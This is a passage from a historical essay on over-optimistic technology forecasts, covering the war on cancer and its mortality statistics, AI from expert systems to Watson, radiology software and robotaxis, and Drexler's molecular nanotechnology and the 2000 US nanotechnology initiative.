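### Who set 1976 as the date for a cure

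According to History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50*, Nixon promised a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* attributes that hope to "many people". Documents from the time suggest it came from Lasker's circle and Congress.

Quinn's advertisement read, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" Three months later, at Quinn's request, Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976. Both houses passed it unanimously in 1970. Rettig dates the final vote to 28 August, but *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing for Congress, gives 30 September. Senator Ralph Yarborough had meanwhile set up a panel of consultants and asked it how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976.

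Nixon (1971) was more careful in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, giving no date and warning of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". But in January of that year he had encouraged the high hopes by telling Congress it was time for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon.

The 1976 date was a weak promise. The advertisement said only "try", and the resolution expressed an opinion but provided no money. Still, Rettig found that nobody in Congress, the NCI or the American Cancer Society called the date preposterous, and that scientists also kept quiet.

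### What the planners expected

Yarborough's panel, led by the investment banker Benno Schmidt, reported late in 1970. It recommended a new cancer agency outside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a budget rising to $1 billion by 1976. The panel's staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission's breeder reactor programme, and he gave the head of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) the ten-volume reactor plan to study. Scientists on the panel disliked this approach. They had phrases such as "centralized control" removed from the report and a defence of freedom in basic research added. The panel predicted "extraordinary rewards" but set no date for a cure.

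Many scientists outside the panel opposed the plan. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, compared it to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Congress compromised by leaving the NCI inside NIH but letting it send its budget directly to the White House.

Once the Act had passed, Schmidt sounded much like Spiegelman. He chaired the President's Cancer Panel (1973), which told Nixon it was worried about "inordinately high expectations" and that nobody should compare the programme to a Moon shot. The panel said that cancer was many diseases, probably with many causes, and that the answers would not come quickly. About half of the $320 million the programme spent on outside work in 1972 went to basic research. In a report published by the National Cancer Institute in 1974, the panel said it was still far too early to put "either a date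 or a price tag" on conquering cancer.

According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Schmidt recalled in 1995 that basic research had clearly needed to come first. The 1973 report is better evidence than a memory more than twenty years old, and it shows that the planners expected a long programme of research. But they had much less reason to stress this in 1970, when they were asking Congress for money.

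Some biologists complained that the war on cancer was depriving basic science of funds. The newsletter The Cancer Letter responded that the National Cancer Institute (NCI) was spending more on basic science than its entire budget for 1970 (*Basic Science Getting More Now From NCI Than Entire Cancer Program*, 1974).

### How deaths can rise while the death rate falls

Cancer mostly kills old people, so a country with a growing number of old people will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. To allow for this, statisticians use age-adjusted mortality, which is the average of the death rates in each age group, weighted by the age structure of one fixed population. The figures below are for an invented town.

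| | First year | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 of them | 50 | 40 |
| People 65 and over | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 of them | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total cancer deaths | 1,450 | 1,960 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, unadjusted | 145 | 178 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted | 145 | 116 |

The age-adjusted rate for the later year applies that year's death rates to the first year's population, which was 90 per cent under 65. This gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 800, or 116. The risk at every age has fallen by a fifth, but 35 per cent more people die because there are twice as many old people.

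*Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) applied this test to the United States. Yearly cancer deaths rose by 56 per cent between 1962 and 1982, from 278,562 to 433,795. Population growth multiplied deaths by about 1.25 and ageing by about 1.15. The remaining factor of 1.09 is the rise in age-adjusted mortality. Bailar and Smith concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer", called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure", and argued for more research on prevention.

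Colleagues had urged Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, because its rising death rate dominated the overall figure. Excluding it turned an 8 per cent rise in cancer mortality since 1950 into a 13 per cent fall. But stomach and cervical cancer had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment, and when Bailar and Smith excluded those too, the rate had barely changed.

### The replies to Bailar and Smith

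Cancer specialists were furious. Their best argument was that death rates respond slowly to better treatment. Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, pointed out that 18 per cent of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972 (The Cancer Letter, *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA*, 1986). James Holland, a pioneer of chemotherapy, added that results from the first important trials of drugs after breast surgery had appeared only in 1976. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford objected to using mortality alone to judge a programme that included basic research and prevention.

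Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, objected that a single average hid two trends. Between 1950 and 1980 cancer death rates had fallen in every age group under 50 and risen in every group above it. They suspected that some of the rise among older people came from doctors recognising cancers they would once have missed. This was a fair point, but most people who die of cancer are over 50, so the improvement among younger people prevented relatively few deaths.

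Others agreed with Bailar and Smith. Officials at the World Health Organization wrote that between 1960 and 1980, age-adjusted cancer mortality in 28 developed countries had risen 19 per cent among men and fallen only 2 per cent among women.

Twelve more years of data made it possible to test the argument about delay. Using these data, Bailar and Gornik (1997) found in *Cancer Undefeated* that mortality in 1994 was still 2.7 per cent higher than in 1982. It had peaked in 1991 and then fallen by 1 per cent. The National Cancer Institute (1997) had calculated a fall of 2.6 per cent. Bailar and Gornik explained that adjusting to the younger population of an earlier decade makes the trend look better because it gives more weight to young people, whose death rates were falling. Either fall was small for treatments that supporters had said in 1986 were already saving lives. But Bailar and Gornik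 also correctly predicted that the decline would continue as the effects of reduced smoking came through.

### The targets for 2000, 2015 and 2047

By the time Bailar and Smith published, the NCI had already set a new target of halving age-adjusted cancer mortality by 2000, in a 1986 monograph edited by Greenwald and Edward Sondik. Bailar and Smith thought this unrealistic. Greenwald called it achievable "if the country is willing to make the effort".

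From 1994, the cancer death rate would have had to fall by about 11 per cent a year to reach the target of half its 1986 level by 2000. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) reports a fall of 34 per cent from the 1991 peak to 2023, or about 1.3 per cent a year. At that pace, the rate would reach the target in about 2046.

In 2003 the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. This was far more ambitious than halving the death rate, and he allowed less time for it, though he did not promise to eliminate the disease itself. In 2021 cancer still killed about 600,000 Americans.

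President Biden's goal was more modest. In 2022 he relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a programme he had led as vice-president, and aimed to cut the death rate by at least half in 25 years. That requires a fall of 2.7 per cent a year, about twice the average since 1991. This would be a large improvement, but not far beyond past progress.

The average annual decline in the death rate since 1991 is also slower than the 2 per cent that Dario Amodei uses as his baseline for progress against cancer. Measuring from 1991 makes the decline look larger, because the rate peaked that year. By Bailar and Gornik's figures, it rose 7 per cent between 1970 and 1991, so by 2023 it was only about 29 per cent lower than just before the Act. The number of deaths has kept growing, from 529,904 in 1993 to a projected 626,140 in 2026, because the US population has grown and aged.

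### Why survival can rise without saving lives

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly survey, reports that five-year relative survival reached 70 per cent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. In the mid-1970s it was about half. Relative survival compares patients with similar people in the general population, so that deaths from other causes do not lower the figure.

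Survival rates can improve through earlier diagnosis alone. Suppose a tumour will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it at 67, when he feels ill, he survives three years. If a scan finds it at 63, he survives seven years and counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70.

Screening can also find growths that would never have harmed anyone. If 50 of 100 cancer patients are alive after five years, the five-year survival rate is 50 per cent. If doctors then find 50 more people with harmless tumours, the rate rises to 100 out of 150, or 67 per cent, even though the same 50 people die. Reported cases of prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990, as a new blood test came into use, without any visible effect on deaths.

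Such a diagnosis can harm patients. In an early breast screening programme that the institute helped run, a later review of 506 very small growths found that 66 were not cancer. The oncologist Otis Brawley writes in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* that nearly all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it.

However, earlier diagnosis does not explain some of the recent gains well. Five-year survival for patients whose cancer had already spread to distant parts of the body rose from 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 35 per cent. Better scans may have raised the figure a little by detecting small amounts of spread in healthier patients, which moved them into this group, but new drugs probably account for much of the increase.

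Those drugs came partly from basic research that nobody in 1971 could have planned in detail. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, points to the discovery of cancer-causing genes in normal cells and to treatments that use the immune system. It also describes metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer that has spread, as curable in more than half of cases, but national five-year survival is 35 per cent. Leading hospitals often treat fitter patients and adopt new drugs sooner, so the best results are a poor guide to how most patients fare.

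### Less smoking, more screening and better treatment

The American Cancer Society estimates that the fall in cancer mortality since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths. It credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but does not say how many deaths each averted.

Goddard and colleagues (2024) modelled deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*. Of about 5.9 million deaths averted, they credited roughly 80 per cent to prevention and screening and 20 per cent to treatment. Reduced smoking alone accounted for more than half of the total. Treatment accounted for most of the breast cancer deaths averted, about three-quarters of a million.

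Goddard and colleagues' total is higher than the American Cancer Society's, although it covers only five cancers, because the society compares actual deaths against the number expected if death rates had stayed at their 1991 level. Goddard and colleagues instead estimate how many more people would have died without the prevention, screening and treatment, so they have to guess how many Americans would have gone on smoking.

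The 20 per cent figure is probably too low for cancer as a whole. The five cancers cause only about half of cancer deaths, and they do not include leukaemia, lymphoma or testicular cancer, for which drugs have made the most difference. Counting deaths also gives the same weight to a child who lives another seventy years as to a man who lives another five.

Even if treatment's true share were twice as large, most of the gain would still have come from elsewhere, much of it from a decline in smoking, which doctors knew caused cancer before the war on cancer began. Yarborough's panel estimated in 1970 that an end to smoking would prevent 15 per cent of all cancer deaths. Acting on that did not require a research breakthrough, but progress was slow. In 1986 Lewis Kuller, a scientific adviser to the NCI, called the amount NIH spent on smoking "ridiculous" given the size of the problem.

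### Childhood leukaemia and pancreatic cancer

Treatment has succeeded most clearly against acute lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer most common in children. Farber achieved remissions in children with acute leukaemia in the 1940s, and by the 1960s NCI doctors were keeping many young patients alive with combinations of drugs. The President's Cancer Panel wrote in 1973 that a child with this leukaemia had a good chance of a normal lifespan if the first doctors to treat the child chose the right drugs. Today about nine in ten such children live at least five years after diagnosis. Bailar and Gornik, who were sceptical about cancer treatment in general, attributed the better outlook for children with cancer entirely to treatment.

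Treatment for pancreatic cancer has improved much less than treatment for leukaemia. Only about 13 per cent of patients survive five years after diagnosis, and the disease is now the third-largest cause of cancer deaths in the United States. It rarely causes clear symptoms until it has spread, and drugs work poorly against it. Leukaemia was easier to treat because its cells circulate in the blood, where drugs can reach them, and doctors can tell from a blood sample within days or weeks whether a drug is working.

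Farber and Lasker had good reason in 1969 to be excited about progress against childhood leukaemia, but they could infer little from it about how soon other cancers would become treatable. Childhood leukaemia also affected few people. Of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993, only 1,699 were under 15, so curing all of those children would have cut the national total by about a third of 1 per cent.

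## Artificial intelligence, 1980 to 2022, from expert systems to self-driving cars

After the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s, many AI researchers gave up on general problem-solvers and wrote programs that encoded detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. These expert systems were the first AI programs to save large companies substantial amounts of money, and they started a boom that lasted for most of the 1980s. Promises during the boom were mostly about commercial tools. A collection of old forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on the growth of computing power and had little connection to expert systems.

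### How an expert system works

An expert system stores knowledge as rules, each with conditions and an action. The program compares the rules with a list of facts about the case, applies one that matches, updates the facts and starts again. It stops when no rule matches. Here are two invented rules for checking computer orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no drive controller, add a controller.
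2. If the order has more circuit boards than its cabinets have slots, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and enough boards to fill one cabinet. Rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller, which is also a circuit board. The order now has one board too many for the cabinet, so rule 2 matches and the program adds a second cabinet. Neither rule refers to the other, so an engineer can start with a few rules and add more later.

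Then the manufacturer brings out a drive with a built-in controller. The program still adds a separate, unnecessary controller and a cabinet to hold it. A salesperson would notice the mistake, but the program has no information about what a controller is for. Someone has to find the faulty rule, correct it and check that the correction hasn't interfered with other rules.

In medicine such errors could be fatal. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, and in one test on meningitis cases specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford doctors. But John McCarthy (1996) noted that if a user told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of untreated diarrhoea first. McCarthy expected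 a doctor to know this and find the treatment elsewhere, so MYCIN was safe only with a user who already knew what it had left out. Hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

### What R1 saved and why it was hard to maintain

The most successful expert system, R1, later called XCON, checked computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from so many components that most of the company's computers were one of a kind, and several attempts to write an ordinary program to check the orders had failed. R1 completed each order and drew diagrams showing where the parts went. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott described how he wrote a first version with about 250 rules in three months. It could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, because the special cases had taken twice as many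 rules as the basic task.

Late in 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that the people doing the job did not normally work out. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* gives a lower estimate of $25 million, and reports that R1 had by then processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy.

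Few other systems did as well. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each.

R1 was also expensive to keep up to date, because Digital kept changing its products. AT&T engineers studied R1's problems before building a similar system for telephone equipment. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) reported that R1 had grown to as many as 6,000 rules and that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed every year. If the rules changed at the same rate, Digital had to rewrite about ten every working day. No one person could understand all the rules, so the company divided them into modules and gave each to a specialist.

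### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's government announced a ten-year plan to go far beyond programs like R1 by building a "fifth generation" of computers that would hold conversations, understand speech and pictures, learn and make decisions. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, warned Americans that Japan might dominate the world's information business. They reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million, that companies would match or double that sum, and that the machines should raise the productivity of professionals and clerks "by orders of magnitude".

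The project's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built special machines with up to 512 processors to do this quickly. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts the investment at about ¥54 billion over 11 years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million, so the government spent roughly what it had planned.

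Edward Feigenbaum later helped evaluate the project he had warned about. The machines reached their planned speed of about 150 million logical steps a second, but the researchers had built applications only as demonstrations, and Japan's computer manufacturers had lost interest. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) judged that the project had met its technical goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He partly blamed the "artificial setup" in which researchers wrote applications for users who did not exist.

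Shapiro was comparing the results with the project's engineering aims, but the project failed to meet the promises of 1981, since nobody could hold a conversation with the machines. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the government was offering to give the software away. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals". The project had at least trained hundreds of engineers.

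### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, responded with its own programme. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It proposed an autonomous land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the planners chose projects they thought would appeal to the armed services.

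The plan gave an example of why the military wanted more adaptable computers. In a recent war, four aircraft had approached a radar together and then split off in different directions. The radar followed the middle of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home took several days to correct the fault and send new software to the front. DARPA proposed to solve such problems partly with expert systems, but these could also fail in situations their programmers had not foreseen.

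DARPA spent over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. The land vehicle slowly followed a test road in Colorado, but shadows and changing light could confuse it, and the army never got a robot scout. Roland and Shiman (2002) found in *Strategic Computing* that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its purpose and achievements, though most thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. DARPA's AI research in these years had one clear success, a planning program that helped schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later said that this program alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

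### A warning in 1984 and the second AI winter

Some researchers expected trouble while the boom was still growing. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which DARPA's vehicles failed to move, Japan gave up, every new AI company collapsed and nobody could get funding. He said some people called this an "AI winter". He thought even a milder version unlikely, according to the published discussion, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985).

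Another speaker, Roger Schank, explained how it might happen. Large companies had set up AI groups faster than universities could train people to work in them. When the groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. Schank also admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within ten years and had not delivered them. But Ron Ohlander of DARPA saw few "wild-eyed people" in government and expected the money to continue.

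Schank was closer to the truth. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 once cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. But the worst case did not happen. Japan continued its project until 1992, and by 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use. Companies kept using rule-based programs for jobs such as checking orders and loan applications, but mostly stopped calling them AI.

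### IBM Watson in cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a program that searched a large store of text for answers, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Within days, IBM and the speech-software company Nuance said they expected to have products for doctors in 18 to 24 months. IBM met that schedule, announcing its first commercial products for cancer care in February 2013. That autumn the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas said it would use Watson in its "Moon Shots" programme, which aimed to end cancer.

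Watson for Oncology, the main product, read a patient's details and ranked the possible treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained it, largely on invented patients. In the best-known test, at a hospital in Bengaluru, Watson's recommendations agreed with those of the hospital's specialists in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement was much lower in some other countries and for some other cancers. Even perfect agreement would have been of little use to a hospital, because its doctors were already making the same choices. IBM never showed in a controlled trial that Watson's advice helped patients live longer.

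MD Anderson spent about $62 million on its version of Watson and never used it to treat patients. University of Texas auditors reported that it did not work with the hospital's new electronic records system. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents, which showed that specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one invented case, a man was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell most of its health business to an investment firm, which renamed it Merative, and Watson for Oncology is no longer on sale.

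### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, though he said it might take ten. The first deadline fell in 2021 and the second in late 2026.

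He was partly right about accuracy. In January 2020 Google researchers reported that their system had read a set of mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. The best evidence from ordinary practice is a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to a single radiologist, which reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers.

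Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, so the final results, published in January 2026, compared how many cancers appeared between screenings in each group. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so the software was at least as safe as a second reader. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, and only on one type of scan.

Hinton's advice was badly wrong about employment. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, about 1,200, and many could not fill their vacancies for qualified staff. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, although it was using hundreds of AI programs. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

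The number of radiologists needed depends on all the work they do and on how many scans doctors order. A study in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest advising colleagues, supervising scans, teaching and carrying out procedures. If software halved the time spent on images, the total work would fall by 18 per cent. A 22 per cent rise in the number of patients would then restore it. Training a radiologist in the United States also takes at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have been short of new specialists from about 2021, when demand was growing.

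### Self-driving cars by 2020

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004 with a desert race, in which the best entry covered about 7 miles of a course of more than 140. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Such fast progress made it easy to believe that driverless cars would soon work on city streets, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened |
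|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy | About 2017 | Small taxi service with safety monitors from June 2025 |
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ended funding for its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not met |
| General Motors, 2017 | Large-scale service in big cities | 2019 | Stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
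| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026 |

Waymo opened a driverless ride-hailing service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so a modest prediction that some people could hail a driverless car by 2020 would have been right. Useful service in a big, crowded city came about four years late, when Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

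In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and 15 million rides during 2025. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. These are real businesses, but Uber alone arranged about 38 million trips a day worldwide in late 2025, several hundred times as many as Waymo and Baidu together. Forecasters had expected most rides to be driverless by 2021 and private cars to be able to drive themselves anywhere, and both goals were still far off.

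Self-driving cars have done much better on safety than on sales. Waymo reported that over 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than it would expect from human drivers in the same cities. The company did the analysis itself, but American regulators require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. That distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths, because Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles and human drivers would have had only one or two.

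### What held these systems back

Rare situations caused trouble for nearly all of them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but investigators found that its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road.

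Neural networks solved much of this problem by learning from millions of examples, so engineers don't have to write a rule for each one. Language models now also have much of the everyday knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Waymo reduced the remaining risk by driving only in areas it had mapped in detail and by letting its cars request advice from staff. But when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that some blocked the streets.

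Poor fit with the job explains more of what happened to Watson and radiology software. A taxi driver's work is mostly driving, so a car that drives well enough can replace the driver on that trip. Software that reads mammograms has improved enough to be worth using, but it still leaves radiologists with most of their work. Watson gave doctors a second opinion on decisions that they usually found straightforward.

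Liability has been easier to settle for cars than for medicine. Waymo operates its own taxis and can insure them as a fleet, so passengers don't have to worry about who is responsible for the driving. A radiologist who signs a report is still liable for it, whatever the software found, and so has good reason to look at the scan.

Regulation cannot explain most of the wait for robotaxis. Arizona explicitly allowed cars with no driver in March 2018, but Waymo took another two and a half years to offer rides in them to the public there. Regulators did delay some services, and California suspended General Motors' permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

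## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2026

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described machines that would build almost anything by fitting molecules together one at a time. He called the subject nanotechnology. In 2000 the US government used the word much more broadly, for a research programme on any material or device with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Nobody has built Drexler's machines. Products with nanoscale parts are now common, but how far they fulfil the government's promise depends heavily on how one counts them.

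### Drexler's assembler

The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that factories could build smaller factories, and so on down to machines that arranged atoms. Drexler's version was the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a reference book, reprints his description of a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses each one into place, where it bonds to the growing structure. Drexler expected the arm to be fast because some enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, can process almost a million molecules a second.

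Even an arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond, which contains 5 × 10^22 atoms. Assemblers therefore had to build more assemblers. At that speed, a machine of a billion atoms could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, the figure Drexler used, and each copy could then do the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. Drexler therefore expected the products to be cheap. The first assembler might be very expensive, but later ones would cost little more than their raw materials and energy.

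In *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, Drexler worked out the physics of a desktop factory whose machines would stay fixed in place. In one proposed step, a tool presses reactive carbon against a strained double bond on the workpiece, and the carbon attaches. The tool twists a quarter turn to break one of the two bonds still holding the carbon to the tool, then pulls away to break the other. Larger devices would join the parts into bigger ones. An arm a millionth as long as an ordinary one, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a millionth of the time, so Drexler expected output per kilogram of machinery to rise a millionfold.

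*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarizes the 1986 book's predictions: assemblers would manufacture without pollution, open the solar system to settlement and give people something close to immortality. This near-immortality depended on machines small enough to enter cells and repair them. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* raised the prospect of materials more than 50 times stronger than steel of the same weight, and of a Cadillac weighing 100 pounds. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide the tools to overcome disease and combat poverty.

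### The argument with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his own work in nanotechnology, but he thought assemblers were impossible. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his September 2001 article in Scientific American, opens with the question of how soon anyone would see such robots and the answer "never".

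Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction involves perhaps five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre wide, and he argued that a robot would have to control all of them at once. Its fingers would be too fat to fit in that space because they would also be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would often not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, as enzymes do and as ribosomes do when they assemble proteins in cells. The atoms within each molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to grip them.

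Smalley then argued instead that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If they worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would do what solvents and random motion do in a flask. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He suspected that very few reactions were reliable enough to use.

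Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, as chemists had been using them in organic solvents since the 1980s. Smalley's question about the list of reactions was much better, and Drexler replied to it mostly with calculations. Both men also had a stake in the debate. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology and feared that talk of runaway robots would turn the public against it. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

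Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. The National Research Council carried one out at Congress's request and published it in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. The Council's committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such factories could perform, how fast, or with how many errors, and recommended experiments to find out.

### What chemists have built since

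Single atoms can be moved. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, using the tip of a microscope to drag each one across a very cold metal surface. The attraction between atom and tip, which Smalley counted as an obstacle, made this possible. In 2008, a team led from Osaka University wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature by swapping a dozen atoms between a tip and a surface. This took about an hour and a half, or one atom every seven or eight minutes, several hundred million times slower than Drexler's arm.

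Chemists have had more success with machines that work in liquid. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. A ribosome adds many amino acids a second, while Leigh's machine needed hours for each. About 10^18 of the machines working at once produced a few milligrams of the chain. Four years later the group built a molecular arm that could make any of four versions of a product, depending on where the arm held the ingredients.

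These machines support Drexler's claim that positioning molecules can control what they form. They also resemble the enzyme-like tools in solution that Smalley thought chemistry required. They make small molecules from ingredients chosen by chemists, and none can build a copy of itself or anything like the range of products that Drexler described.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

President Clinton made the second promise in January 2000, in a speech at the California Institute of Technology (*Remarks on Science and Technology Investments*, 2000). He asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and doctors detecting tumours only a few cells in size. He proposed spending about $500 million in the first year. The White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) listed seven possible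 breakthroughs and warned, as Clinton did, that many of the goals might take 20 years or more.

That warning makes this promise more careful than those of Lewis Strauss or the cancer campaigners. More than 26 years have passed, so it is reasonable to check the examples.

| Example given in 2000 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Library of Congress in a sugar cube | Achieved for the text of its books |
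| Products built up from atoms and molecules | Some materials, no complex finished goods |
| Vehicles made of material ten times stronger than steel | Single carbon nanotubes are strong enough, but vehicle makers have no bulk material made from them that is |
| Transistors and memory chips millions of times better in speed and efficiency | Large gains, but processor clock speeds have risen less than tenfold |
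| Nanoscale agents that reveal cancerous cells | In use and in trials, but not for tumours of a few cells |
| The finest contaminants removed from water and air | Possible, often with membranes older than the initiative |
| Solar cells twice as efficient | Typical panels rose from about 13 to about 22 per cent |

The Library's books would take up about 10 terabytes as plain text, by a common estimate. One-terabyte memory cards went on sale in 2019, and ten of them fit in roughly the volume of a sugar cube. The example about tumours is the furthest from being achieved. A growth a few millimetres across, near the limit of what ordinary scans show, already contains millions of cells.

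Some of the programme's supporters may have expected far more than this list. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they were thinking of Drexler's molecular manufacturing, not stain-resistant trousers. If so, they funded the programme in the hope that it would lead to molecular manufacturing.

### How to reach a trillion dollars

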